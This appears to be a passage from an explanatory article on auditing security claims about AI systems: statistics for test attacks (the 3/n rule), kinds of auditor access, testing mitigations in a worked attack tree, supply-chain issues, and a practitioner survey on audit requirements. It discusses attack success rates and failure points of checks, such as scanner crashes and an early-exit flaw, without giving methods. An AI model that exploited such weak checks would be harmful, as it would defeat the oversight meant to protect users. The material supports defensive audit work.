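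The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. By the 3/n rule for random checks, 60 test attacks with no successes would support it for that kind of attack. Three successes in 100 attempts would not, because the true rate could still be almost 8% even though the observed rate is 3%. Neither test would provide much evidence about an attacker who used a better method.

Which evidence is useful also depends on what the auditor can access. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. This access is particularly important when a provider relies on non-AI mitigations, because an auditor can't learn from the model's parameters who reviews a decision or what happens when a scanner crashes.

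For the worked tree, the auditor could ask where each probability came from and how many substitute models the testers used. End-to-end tests with and without each mitigation would show whether the later check halves the number of successful attacks. The auditor could use logs to find out whether recruiters perform that check or usually skip it when busy. The auditor should also ask what the system does when a check fails, as SLIFER's emulator often did.

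The provider has to repeat some of this work after changes to the model, the incoming data or the way customers use the system, since old results may no longer apply. Components from other companies make this harder, because a supplier might update a model without telling the provider or refuse to share its test results. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for audit methods from 74 earlier publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. After the survey, they added one requirement, which concerned external components and supply chains.

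The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings, which is good evidence that they consider the requirements relevant. Nobody has yet tested how well the requirements work in real audits, or whether an audit that meets them would have found a problem such as OBELISK's early exit before an attacker did.
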